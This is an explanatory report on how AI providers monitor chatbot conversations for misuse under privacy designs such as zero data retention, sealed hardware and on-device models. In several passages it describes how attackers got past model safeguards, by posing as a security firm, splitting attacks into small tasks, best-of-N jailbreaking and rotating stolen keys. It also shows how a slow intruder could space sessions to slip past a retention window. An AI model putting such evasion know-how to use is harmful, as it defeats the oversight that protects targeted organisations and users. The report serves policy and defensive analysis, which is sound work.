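# Whether AI Providers Can Oversee Conversations They Cannot Read

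## What it means for a provider to be unable to see a conversation

Most people who use a large AI model reach it through a website or an app, which sends their text to servers that a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta owns or rents. The servers run the model and send back its answer. The company that runs the model is the provider, and it looks for misuse mainly by reading this traffic. Automatic filters score what users type and what the model answers, and sometimes a person reads it too.

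Some providers have begun to give up part of their access to users' conversations. In June 2024, Apple announced a cloud service for AI that its own staff could not look into. Meta announced a WhatsApp chat mode on the same pattern in May 2026. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) rates Meta's chat mode as the biggest structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years. In August, OpenAI previewed a system for business customers that is meant to detect misuse without showing its staff any text. Users gain privacy from these systems, but the worry is that a provider that cannot read a conversation also cannot notice anything wrong in it. How far that worry holds depends on what "cannot read" means, because companies use the phrase for very different arrangements.

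In one hypothetical case, an intruder steals an employee's login to a company's AI account and uses the model to break into another firm's network, one small step per session over several weeks. Each request looks like routine system administration, so only someone who can compare the sessions has much chance of noticing the attack.

In the other case, which involves no company, a man uses his personal account to tell a consumer chatbot that he plans to hurt a former business partner on Friday. A single message contains the whole warning, and nobody except possibly the provider can see it.

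### The path of one request

Plaintext is content in readable form, including pictures and sound as well as text. Encryption scrambles plaintext into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the decryption key, the secret number that turns it back. Encryption can protect data in transit, while it crosses a network; at rest, while it sits on a disk; and in use, while a computer is working on it. The first two kinds of protection are routine. This report focuses on protection in use, which is much harder.

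The message from the man with the plan for Friday starts as plaintext on his phone, where he, the app, and anyone who picks up the phone unlocked can read it. Some privacy features protect a conversation only from other people who pick up the phone. OpenAI's "locked chats" of October 2026, for example, hide chosen conversations behind a four-digit PIN, but Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN* notes that they don't change how long OpenAI retains a conversation or the user's training settings.

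The phone then opens a connection to the provider with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the web's ordinary encryption. The phone and the server first agree on a shared secret, even though anyone on the network can observe their exchange. Barking Iguana's *How TLS Works* compares this to settling on a secret language by shouting across a crowded room. They then use the secret to encrypt everything they send. The café's wifi and the telephone company receive ciphertext, but they can still see which two machines are communicating, when, and roughly how much data passes.

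TLS protects a message from everyone between the phone and the provider's server, but the server shares the secret needed to decrypt it. The server decrypts the message, adds the earlier part of the conversation and passes it all to the model as plaintext.

An ordinary model cannot work on text that is still encrypted. It cuts text into short pieces, replaces each piece with numbers and runs those numbers through billions of arithmetic operations to predict what comes next. This works because the numbers stand for words. Good ciphertext has no usable relation to the words it hides. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model could therefore extract nothing meaningful from it, which the formal definition of secure encryption guarantees. Homomorphic encryption does allow computation on ciphertext, but it is still far too slow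 for large models. Some machine therefore has to hold the plaintext while the model runs, and any person or program with enough control over that machine can copy it. On an ordinary service, that includes the provider's filters, its engineers with the right permissions, and an attacker who obtains the same permissions.

The answer is generated as plaintext on the same machines. The server encrypts it for transmission, the user's phone decrypts it, and the provider usually stores a copy of the exchange. Encryption at rest protects that copy if someone steals the disk, but not from the provider's own systems, which hold the key or can use it. This can be true even when the customer controls a master key. According to OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*, written for business customers who supply their own, the customer's data can be decrypted as long as that key is valid; revoking it cuts off access.

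"Encrypted in transit and at rest" is thus an accurate description of a service whose provider can read everything.

### Where the ends are

End-to-end encryption prevents a provider from reading messages between people. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, Celi and colleagues, 2023) defines an end as a system that sends or receives messages. Other systems on the path may help deliver the messages, but confidentiality fails if any of those systems can decrypt them. When one person writes to another on WhatsApp, the two phones are the ends. Only the phones hold the keys, so Meta carries ciphertext it cannot read.

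A chatbot does not fit this picture because the provider's own product receives the message and writes the reply. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues consider a user, Alice, who asks a cloud-based assistant, Hal, about the weather. They conclude that the company offering Hal is not a third party to her question. Alice is more or less talking to the company, so plain TLS already runs from one end of the conversation to the other.

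Some sources count encryption between a user's app and a company's data-processing server as end-to-end encryption. SC Magazine's *End-to-end data encryption* lists it as one variety. Schneier (2026), in *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”*, reproduces the abstract of a law article by Swire, Ahmad and Specter that finds end-to-end encryption throughout modern computing, including in TLS. Under this usage, a chatbot company could, with some technical justification, call its service end-to-end encrypted while still reading every conversation.

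A strong cipher doesn't ensure that the right parties hold the key. In *On End-to-End Encryption*, Hale and Komlo (2022) proposed that a system must meet a separate requirement, "endness", in addition to having secure encryption. Knodel and Fábrega (2025), in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, describe how AI makes this requirement harder to meet, since designers can stretch both *what* an end is and *where* it is. They add that people tend to treat an assistant as a personal tool although it belongs to a corporation, so the user's idea of who is at the other end may well be wrong.

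Meta's new chat mode runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the machine's operator. Christakis and Swire describe the conversation as end-to-end encrypted between the user's device and the TEE, which is physically in Meta's data centre. They write that this is not the same as classical end-to-end encryption, but is the closest functional equivalent for a service that must compute on a server. Knodel and colleagues hold that a TEE cannot stand in for encryption without changing the kind of security on offer, because the design of an encryption scheme relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, while the design of a TEE relies on sound hardware. The two sides disagree about the name and about how far to trust the hardware, but they agree on where the plaintext is.

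Putting the chatbot inside a messaging app complicates this further. Suppose the man pastes a friend's message into his chat with the bot. The provider is an endpoint for his question but a third party to the friend's message, and the friend may never learn that it was shared. Knodel and Fábrega observe that pasting by hand breaks no encryption. But if an app does the copying for him, they argue that it has to keep the processing as private as the original message was.

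A chatbot user would want to know whether the company itself counts as an end, which the phrase "end-to-end encrypted" does not specify.

### Five claims that sound alike

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) commitment, a provider promises not to keep content, but it can still read it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes OpenAI's version, which is open to eligible business customers who connect their own software to its models. OpenAI retains neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request, except that it may keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting. Its filters can read everything while the request runs, but the provider loses the ability to look back later. That loss is serious enough that Anthropic requires business customers who want its strongest models, Fable 5 or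 Mythos 5, to accept 30 days' retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Consumer "temporary chats" offer less protection than ZDR. Christakis and Swire note that OpenAI's temporary chats disappear from the user's history but can stay with the company for up to thirty days.

A provider can also promise that its staff *may not* look at conversations. It stores the content in a form it could open, and relies on permissions, access logs and contract terms to keep curious employees from reading it. These rules can be good and well enforced, but the company that wrote them can write exceptions to them.

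OpenAI makes a stronger claim for Private Safety Processing, the system it previewed in August 2026, which is that software can read the content but staff *cannot*. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it under keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not hold. OpenAI's software reviews it automatically. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the company then sees only the category and severity of an alert, the customer receives the full alert, and staff get no access to the content even when the system flags it. However, a different version of the software could presumably report more to OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* remarked at the time that OpenAI had published no technical detail, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. Outsiders therefore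 could not tell whether staff were technically unable to read the content or only strictly forbidden to.

Sealed hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), also prevents the provider's ordinary software from reading the conversation. In Meta's design, the phone encrypts the message with a short-lived key that it shares only with the TEE. Meta's other machines pass along ciphertext, and the plaintext exists only inside the TEE while the request is being processed. But the TEE runs on a machine in Meta's own building, so the claim that Meta cannot read the message depends on the seal holding.

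The strongest claim is that none of the provider's machines ever holds the conversation in plaintext. Today that nearly always means running the model on the user's own device. Knodel and colleagues define on-device processing as computation that takes place entirely on the physical device, and they exclude cloud space reserved for a single user. Models that run on the device are weaker. Apple's core on-device model had roughly three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) when they wrote, while the largest commercial assistants had hundreds or thousands of times as many.

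### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Labels are so unreliable that it is safer to ask, for each system, where the content is readable, who holds the keys, what signal leaves, and who receives it.

In cryptography, a message is confidential if someone who knows its length but lacks the key cannot guess *any* fact about its content noticeably better than by chance, not even whether it contains a particular word. A safety alert that reads "violence, severe" reveals such a fact, so any system that sends one to an outsider fails this strict test, even if no human ever sees a sentence. That is a decisive objection for messages between two friends, but it is less clear for a chatbot, because the provider was arguably a party to the conversation all along, and a narrow alert tells it much less than it would learn on an ordinary service. It is therefore useful to know how much the signal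 reveals.

| Claim | Where is the content readable? | Who holds the keys? | What signal leaves? | Who receives it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content is not kept | Provider's ordinary servers, during the request | Provider | Whatever the provider's filters produce | Provider |
| Staff may not look | Provider's servers and stored logs | Usually the provider | Up to the full text, where the rules allow | Authorised staff |
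| Staff cannot look, software can (OpenAI's preview) | Automated review systems | Customer, for content that OpenAI stores | Category and severity; a fuller alert | OpenAI gets the short version, the customer the full one |
| Only sealed hardware can read (Meta's design) | Inside the TEE | The user's device and the TEE, for one request | Nothing about the content, unless the user reports it | Meta, if the user reports |
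| No provider machine holds plaintext (model on the device) | User's device | User | None, unless software on the device sends one | Depends on that software |

The two invented cases favor different answers. In the stolen login case, the intruder's requests look harmless in each session over several weeks, so the alert has to come from a system that retains information between sessions and can connect the requests. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing to look for patterns across related interactions. The company whose login the intruder stole is also a sensible recipient for the alert, since it can check what its employee was really doing, provided that the intruder is not reading the alerts too.

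One message is enough to detect the man's plan for Friday, so his case doesn't require pattern detection. The problem in his case is in the last column. He has no employer or security team behind his account, so a full alert sent to the customer would go to him.

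## How providers monitor conversations they can read

On an ordinary service, the provider has several chances to stop the intruder with the stolen login or the man planning an assault on Friday. First, companies train their models to refuse requests for help with crimes. The model has to process the plaintext anyway, so refusing doesn't reduce the user's privacy any further. But if the model refuses to help the man plan his assault, he can close the app, and no one at the company learns that he asked.

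A model can also judge only the content it receives. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models for several break-ins at once, according to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Fortune (2025) reported that the attackers got around the model's training by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent without the rest of the plan.

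### From classifier to investigator

Providers therefore add automatic filters, known as safety classifiers, which score the text separately from the model. A classifier can run during a request and block the answer before the user sees it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes classifiers that block work on ransomware or mass data theft on Anthropic's most capable models. Security professionals can go through a verification programme to get help with riskier tasks that attackers also perform. A provider can discard the text once the classifier has scored it but keep the score, as Anthropic does for customers with zero data retention agreements.

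A provider can review earlier requests only if it stores them. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days on its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models. The logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs, but they then become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI can withdraw this exemption for particular models while it investigates or tries to prevent a severe risk, but it must first notify the customer in writing. It may then store and read whatever its classifiers flag.

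If Anthropic's systems flag a consumer chat as violating its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

Some cases then go to a person. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* describes both automated tools and human review on ChatGPT. Many requests are ambiguous and require judgement. Someone who asks for a translation or a code change may be running a scam or doing their job, and OpenAI says that it looks at patterns of behaviour more than at isolated exchanges. The man's message about Friday is much less ambiguous. According to BGR, a conversation that suggests a risk of physical harm to others can go to human reviewers, who may involve the police.

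Human reviewers see very little of what providers can read. Some of the most detailed public figures appear in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in which the security blog ai.rud.is summarizes a 186-page document. They cover Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use, which is separate from its monitoring of customers. Software checks all of one category of internal traffic but samples only 0.02% of another. About 50 records a week reach a human researcher.

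When investigators confirm misuse, providers usually ban the account. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators had identified them. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the study included only those with enough detail to analyse. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusers. Both companies also publish threat reports, which help other providers and governments recognise the same methods.

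A ban works less well on a stolen account, because it would lock out the employee whose login the intruder took, and the intruder could switch to another account.

| Layer | Does it need plaintext? | Does it need storage? | Does it need a human reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's refusal | Yes, while the model runs | No | No |
| Safety classifier | Yes, while it scores the text | No, though the provider may keep the score | No |
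| Abuse log | Yes, when the provider searches it | Yes | No, if software does the searching |
| Human review | Yes | Yes, until someone opens the case | Yes |
| Account ban | Usually, as evidence | Usually | Not necessarily |
| Threat report | Yes | Yes, for as long as the investigation lasts | Yes |

### Misuse that no single request reveals

An attacker who splits the work into small enough requests can get past both the model and a classifier that scores one request at a time. Axios quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. An honest administrator might ask either question, but the combination is more worrying.

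Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, an attack on the safeguards themselves. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Checking the successful version again on its own may not help, because the safeguards already failed to stop it, but the provider can detect the attacker from the failed attempts around it.

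Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's threat report for September, describes a much larger operation. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies and companies in healthcare, energy and finance. They ran several projects in parallel, with one team's AI agents attempting break-ins while others surveyed foreign governments' networks or searched security products for unknown flaws. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could continue where the last one stopped. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity.

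This case shows that real attackers do spread their work over many sessions. It is weaker evidence that the provider has to look across sessions to catch them, because Anthropic doesn't explain in its account how it detected the group. The saved files might even have helped a filter that checked only one session at a time, since a conversation that starts with a list of targets and stolen passwords doesn't look like routine administration. Some detection also starts outside the company. Anthropic first identified a Russian influence operation described in the same report after a tip from a group that tracks the Wagner mercenary organisation.

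Stolen credentials are a better reason to look across sessions. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or key against that same customer, and that it caught several of these attacks *only* by looking across many requests over time. This directly supports the argument, although outsiders cannot check it without Anthropic's records. In similar cases from the September report, one criminal group used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and a lone political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the malicious requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The hypothetical intruder with the stolen login does much the same thing more slowly.

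### The 30-day rule

Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement for its strongest models took effect on June 9, 2026. It covers Mythos and the Fable models, which share Mythos's underlying model but have additional safeguards. The requirement applies even when a customer uses the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, added in November, as the newest additions.

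The rule affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analysis for corporate buyers, warned that the rule overrode those agreements for any traffic to the new models, with no way to opt out. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

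In a passage of its August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the storage rule would be unpopular and would put its business at real risk, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests. Companies don't usually accept this kind of commercial risk for show, so Anthropic probably believes its own security argument, but that doesn't settle how long the storage needs to last.

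Many customers accepted the security argument but still found the rule hard to comply with. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why. A regulated firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal papers, non-public information or drug-safety reports. The firm's own staff are cleared to review such material, but Anthropic's staff are not. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that these customers objected to the reviewer, not to review itself.

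A commenter in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* distrusted the time limit because the company had promised deletion after 30 days in "almost all cases", which left it free to keep some data longer. Anthropic's current wording is "at least 30 days". The same commenter noted that "all traffic" can include a programmer's entire codebase when they use an AI coding agent.

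The company has since softened the rule. It offers eligible customers a temporary exemption, during which its real-time classifiers still check their traffic. In late November, it began letting businesses keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers who use the system must still keep the data for 30 days.

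### What a month of storage adds

Anthropic's argument shows why a provider might need to keep some data for some time. Help Net Security noted that the company asks to store data for "a meaningful period of time" but does not argue that the period has to be 30 days.

The incidents in the September threat report varied widely in length. One attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. A week of logs would cover either attack in full, but only part of the three-week and month-long campaigns that ran on stolen keys. Part of a campaign may still be enough for a detector to recognise it.

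A longer window helps most against an attacker who deliberately works slowly. As a made-up example, suppose that a detector has to see five related sessions before it can raise an alert, and that the intruder with the stolen login works one session every three days. A 30-day window contains about ten of those sessions and a 7-day window contains two or three, so the detector would catch the intruder only with the longer window. The intruder could still avoid detection by working once every eight days, but a job of twelve sessions would then take almost three months instead of about five weeks, and the employee might change the password in the meantime. The real numbers would depend on how many related requests a detector needs, which would be useful information for an attacker.

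A provider could store only the classifier scores, which reveal much less than the text. This would help it catch an attacker whose requests often score as suspicious, but would do little to catch the intruder, whose requests all look routine. A month of low scores could equally come from an honest user.

Stored text also helps when the provider learns of a problem late. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million chats from its human-feedback contractors, outside workers who help it evaluate models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they flagged. But Anthropic still had transcripts, and it ran a new classifier over them. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the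 classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. If Anthropic had deleted everything after 30 days, it could have searched only the last month of the eleven-month period.

This is an argument for keeping data for a year, which few banks or hospitals would accept. Storing data beyond 30 days still has benefits, so choosing a month is a compromise between detection and privacy.

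Anthropic could test the 30-day retention period by rerunning its detectors on past campaigns, with the logs cut to one day, a week or two weeks, and publishing how many it would still have caught. No one appears to have published such a comparison. For now, outsiders can say in favor of 30 days only that it is plausible and matches OpenAI's default for ordinary API logs.

### Finding patterns without reading individual chats

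Providers can also study how people use a model without having staff read individual conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic described a tool for this called Clio. Its *Data Handling & Retention* help pages present Clio as a way to analyse usage patterns while protecting user data. A model first summarises each conversation. Software then converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together. A model writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details, and the system drops any group that contains too few users. For each remaining group, analysts see its size and a title such as "help with job applications", along with the description.

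Anthropic has also used Clio to find misuse. It reported finding a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, even though no single conversation necessarily broke the rules. This is a kind of cross-session monitoring, and it didn't require a suspicious chat as a starting point.

In February 2025, Anthropic described a related method for monitoring models that operate a computer for a user. The system summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. This can expose, for example, a click farm, whose clicks are harmful only in large numbers. Anthropic also uses Clio in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work.

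These tools reduce what staff see, but the software still needs the plaintext of every conversation it summarises, and it usually needs a stored collection of conversations to compare. They also suit some kinds of misuse better than others. A rule that hides small groups to protect privacy would still show a large network of spammers, but it would hide the man with the plan for Friday, who is one person with one message.

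### How well monitoring works

Most of the public evidence consists of cases that the providers caught. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied do not show how many others went unnoticed. The share of these accounts that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

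Classifiers flag some innocent requests and miss some harmful ones. In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers published figures for both kinds of error from a prototype designed to block help with weapons, including chemical weapons. In the company's own tests, the prototype cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

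The company also discusses both errors in its 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic judges it "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break the models' cybersecurity safeguards. It also reports that the models very rarely refuse harmless requests in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it works on the false-alarm rate, and it expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless or borderline requests. These statements concern refusing or blocking requests as they arrive, which is a different task from finding a patient intruder in a month of logs.

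ai.rud.is reports that a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. But nobody has independently measured how much misuse any provider catches in its live customer traffic, or how many innocent customers it flags. Outsiders therefore have no baseline for checking a provider's claim that a more private system detects misuse as well as ordinary monitoring does.

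## Running the model and its safety filters inside sealed hardware

Meta's Incognito Chat, announced on 13 May 2026, uses confidential inference, which means the model runs inside sealed hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Safety filters can run there too and read the same plaintext as the model, but Meta never learns what they find. The system therefore keeps the automated part of ordinary monitoring but loses nearly all the steps that normally follow it.

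Meta first built its Private Processing infrastructure for smaller jobs. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) presented it as a way to summarise unread messages and suggest wording for new ones. Prompts to the Meta AI chatbot inside WhatsApp still went to Meta's servers in readable form, as Christakis and Swire point out. Incognito Chat moved the conversation itself into the TEE. Meta's launch statement, *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, contrasts it with other companies' incognito modes, whose operators can still see the questions and answers. At launch, Incognito Chat handled only text.

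### One message, step by step

Suppose the man with the plan for Friday opens Incognito Chat. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes what happens next.

Before his phone sends any of the chat, it collects an anonymous credential from Meta, a token that proves the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user. The phone checks the token against keys distributed by Fastly, an outside network company, so Meta cannot give him a specially marked token and recognise it later.

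The phone then has to reach one of Meta's sealed machines without revealing to Meta where the request comes from. Using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP, it wraps the request in two layers of encryption and sends it to a relay at Fastly, which can see the phone's internet address but cannot decrypt either layer. Fastly removes the address and forwards the rest to Meta's gateway. The gateway decrypts the outer layer, finds a valid token and picks a machine, but only the TEE on that machine can decrypt the inner layer. Meta therefore knows that some WhatsApp user made the request, but Meta and Fastly would have to collude to link it to an internet address.

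The relay doesn't fully hide from Meta who uses the mode. Once Meta's gateway has picked a machine, some features send the rest of the traffic straight to it, and Meta may then see the phone's address. According to AI Directory's *WhatsApp launches Incognito Chat private talks with Meta AI*, WhatsApp says it can see that an account has used the feature. More importantly, the relay protects the choice of machine. If Meta's systems could identify who sent a request, a dishonest employee could steer one person's chats to a machine they had tampered with. Because the systems can't, an attacker who wants one user's chats has to compromise the whole system.

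The phone now needs proof that it has reached a real TEE running the right code, which it gets through remote attestation. When the sealed machine starts up, a security processor inside its AMD chip calculates a fingerprint of the first software the machine loads. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would be different if anyone had changed the software. Each layer of software then checks the fingerprint of the next one before loading it. The Nvidia graphics processors that do the model's arithmetic have to pass a similar check, or the machine shuts down.

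When the phone connects, the TEE creates a new public and private key pair. The AMD chip signs a statement containing the fingerprints, its firmware version, a fingerprint of the new public key and a random number just sent by the phone. WhatsApp carries a copy of AMD's root key, so the phone can trace the signature back to AMD without relying on Meta's word. The public key ties the statement to this connection. Without it, a dishonest server could present a genuine statement from another machine and read the traffic itself. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old statement. The security firm Trail of Bits found in its audit that an earlier version of the system lacked this number, according to its report *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

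A signature shows which code is running, but not whether anyone should trust it. For that, the phone relies on a log kept by Cloudflare, another outside company. Meta submits the fingerprint of each release, Cloudflare signs it, and the phone sends nothing to a TEE that cannot produce a current signature from Cloudflare. Meta could still write bad code, but it could not run that code on users' messages without leaving an entry that outsiders can look up. It has also promised to give eligible researchers the logged programs.

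The man's phone sends his message only at this point, encrypted with a short-lived key. Inside the TEE, a program that Meta calls the orchestrator decrypts the message and passes it to one or more models, over connections that use the same kind of attestation. The answer returns to the phone encrypted with a key that only the phone and the TEE hold.

The TEE discards the text when the request ends. The orchestrator has no database, and Meta has switched off a cache in which model servers often store intermediate results for later requests. The chatbot therefore keeps no record of earlier messages, so the phone has to resend the earlier conversation with each new one.

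| Stage | What the relay knows | What Meta's ordinary systems know | What the TEE knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone collects a token | Nothing about the chat | A genuine WhatsApp app wants access | Nothing |
| Relay forwards the connection | The phone's internet address | The token is valid, and which machine will handle the chat | Someone wants to connect |
| Phone sends the message and gets an answer | The address and some ciphertext, if traffic still passes through the relay | Ciphertext, and possibly the address if traffic goes direct | The whole conversation so far |
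| Request ends | Nothing new | Approved technical logs and counters | Nothing it can recover later |

### What Meta lets out of the TEE

Meta has disabled remote access to its sealed machines, so its engineers cannot log in to find out why one has failed. The design therefore lets some technical information out. Engineers can receive error messages that match a pre-approved list, records with fields such as a request number and error type, and counters that contain only numbers. They can also see processor and memory use.

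The rules that select these logs are part of the software that the AMD chip fingerprints. If an engineer changed the rules to include users' prompts, the fingerprint would change too, and phones would reject the new version until Meta had entered it in Cloudflare's log. This protection is much stronger than an internal policy against logging prompts, because Meta cannot quietly make an exception.

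Web search is a bigger opening. When a question needs recent information, the model may write a search query based on the conversation. That query leaves the TEE in plaintext and passes through Meta's ordinary systems to an outside search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. It doesn't attach the user's identity, and users can inspect the exact queries or turn search off.

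If the man asks when his former partner's office opens on Friday, the partner's name might well appear in a search query. Meta would then have a readable part of the conversation, but it wouldn't know who wrote it, and the query would probably leave out the threat. That makes the query almost useless for safety, but it is still a real exception to the privacy protection, because a search for a rare disease or a named person can be revealing even without the searcher's name.

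### Filters that read the chat but report to nobody

The model's training still applies inside the TEE. If it has learned to refuse a request for help with a bomb, it refuses there too, and the TEE sends the refusal to the phone encrypted, like any other answer. According to WRTV's *WhatsApp rolls out incognito AI chats to protect user privacy*, Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the mode has safety features to stop the chatbot from answering questions about harmful topics and that it will try to steer people towards helpful information.

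Separate classifiers are a second line of defence. Christakis and Swire write that Meta runs three tools inside the TEE: Llama Guard 2, which checks prompts and answers for harmful content; Llama Code Shield, which looks for insecure code; and CyberSec Eval 2, which assesses how readily a model helps with cyberattacks. This list is doubtful because it rests on an older Meta page about Llama 3, while they report that Incognito Chat uses a newer model, Muse Spark. CyberSec Eval 2 is also unlikely to be screening live chats, because it is a set of tests that developers run on a model.

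The white paper is better evidence that classifiers exist, although it names none. Meta writes that some of the models may classify their inputs, and the paper's list of TEE components includes an "integrity database" and a file of thresholds for integrity checks. "Integrity" is Meta's usual word for enforcing its rules against abuse.

Meta also tries to keep the classifiers' results inside the sealed hardware. If a classifier's reply were longer whenever it flagged something, an employee watching the encrypted traffic could work out the verdict from the reply's size. Meta says it designed the system so that neither it nor WhatsApp can observe such clues. That seems to rule out even a daily count of the requests the filters refused, from which the company could learn something about its classifiers without identifying anyone.

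Christakis and Swire also describe a temporary block on users who repeatedly try to get around the safety layer, and they argue that it can work entirely inside the TEE. This is plausible within a single chat, because the phone resends the conversation each time and the software could count the refusals in it. It is harder to see how a block could outlast the chat, since the TEE keeps nothing from it. The phone could keep count, but someone determined enough to attack the filters might also tamper with the app. The TEE could instead send Meta a message to stop issuing tokens to that account, but this would reveal which user a classifier had flagged. The white paper doesn't describe a block of any kind.

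Meta can cap the number of requests, since each token works only a limited number of times. That would slow down the attacker from the last section who sends hundreds of versions of one forbidden prompt, but also anyone else who used the chatbot that much, because the cap doesn't depend on what people write.

A person at Meta can read a chat only if the user reports it. As with ordinary WhatsApp messages, the user chooses to send that exchange to the company and so gives up the encryption for it. This is useful when the chatbot has insulted someone or given them dangerous advice. It does little about a dangerous user, because a chat with software includes no other person who could report a threat, as the recipient could in a chat between two people.

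Meta still decides how strict the filters are, because it writes the thresholds and loads them into the TEE. Users can ask WhatsApp for a report of their own requests that includes fingerprints of shared components such as the integrity models. Two users could compare their reports to check that Meta had applied the same filters to both. Ordinary services offer no such check, so the operator can loosen or tighten a filter for one customer without anyone outside finding out.

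OpenAI's Tetali argues more broadly in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that safety doesn't require wide access to users' data, and that remote attestation and related methods can support both strong safeguards and privacy. The matching fingerprints modestly support his view, but they don't show that a filter works well. Meta keeps its models and their standing instructions private, so outsiders can judge the filters only by sending test prompts and seeing which ones the service refuses.

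### "Cannot read, cannot moderate"

In Meta's design, the software inside the TEE can read the chat and refuse to answer, which is moderation by any ordinary definition. The company itself cannot read the chat, so it cannot do anything that depends on a person knowing about it. Christakis and Swire discuss the main worry about this design under the slogan "cannot read, cannot moderate", which does not distinguish between the software and the company.

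In the man's case, the software can respond as it would on an ordinary service, by declining to help him plan and suggesting that he talk to someone. But Incognito Chat has no human reviewer who might involve the police, so the system can do nothing more if the refusal doesn't change his mind.

The intruder with the stolen login would find the filters even easier to evade if a business service copied the design of Incognito Chat, which is a consumer product. The filters would judge each session without any record of the others, so the intruder could hide the overall plan by starting a new chat for each step. Christakis and Swire say that classifiers tend to miss requests that build up over many exchanges, with or without a TEE. Within one long chat, Meta's filters are at no extra disadvantage, because the phone sends them the full history every time.

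Meta also can't go back and review past chats, the way Anthropic reviewed the contractor chats it had run with some classifiers switched off. If Meta made a similar mistake and loaded a threshold that let far too much through, it could fix the error quickly, because phones require a list of withdrawn components that Cloudflare signed within the past 24 hours. The log would show when Meta had released the faulty version, but nobody could ever find out what the chatbot had told people before the fix.

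Mistaken refusals would be nearly as hard to detect. A nurse who asks about a fatal dose and gets a refusal may close the app and look elsewhere. An ordinary service would log her question, and an engineer might notice hundreds like it. With sealed hardware, Meta would learn about the refusal only if she reported it, and people who have just asked an embarrassing question in a private mode may be reluctant to send it to the company.

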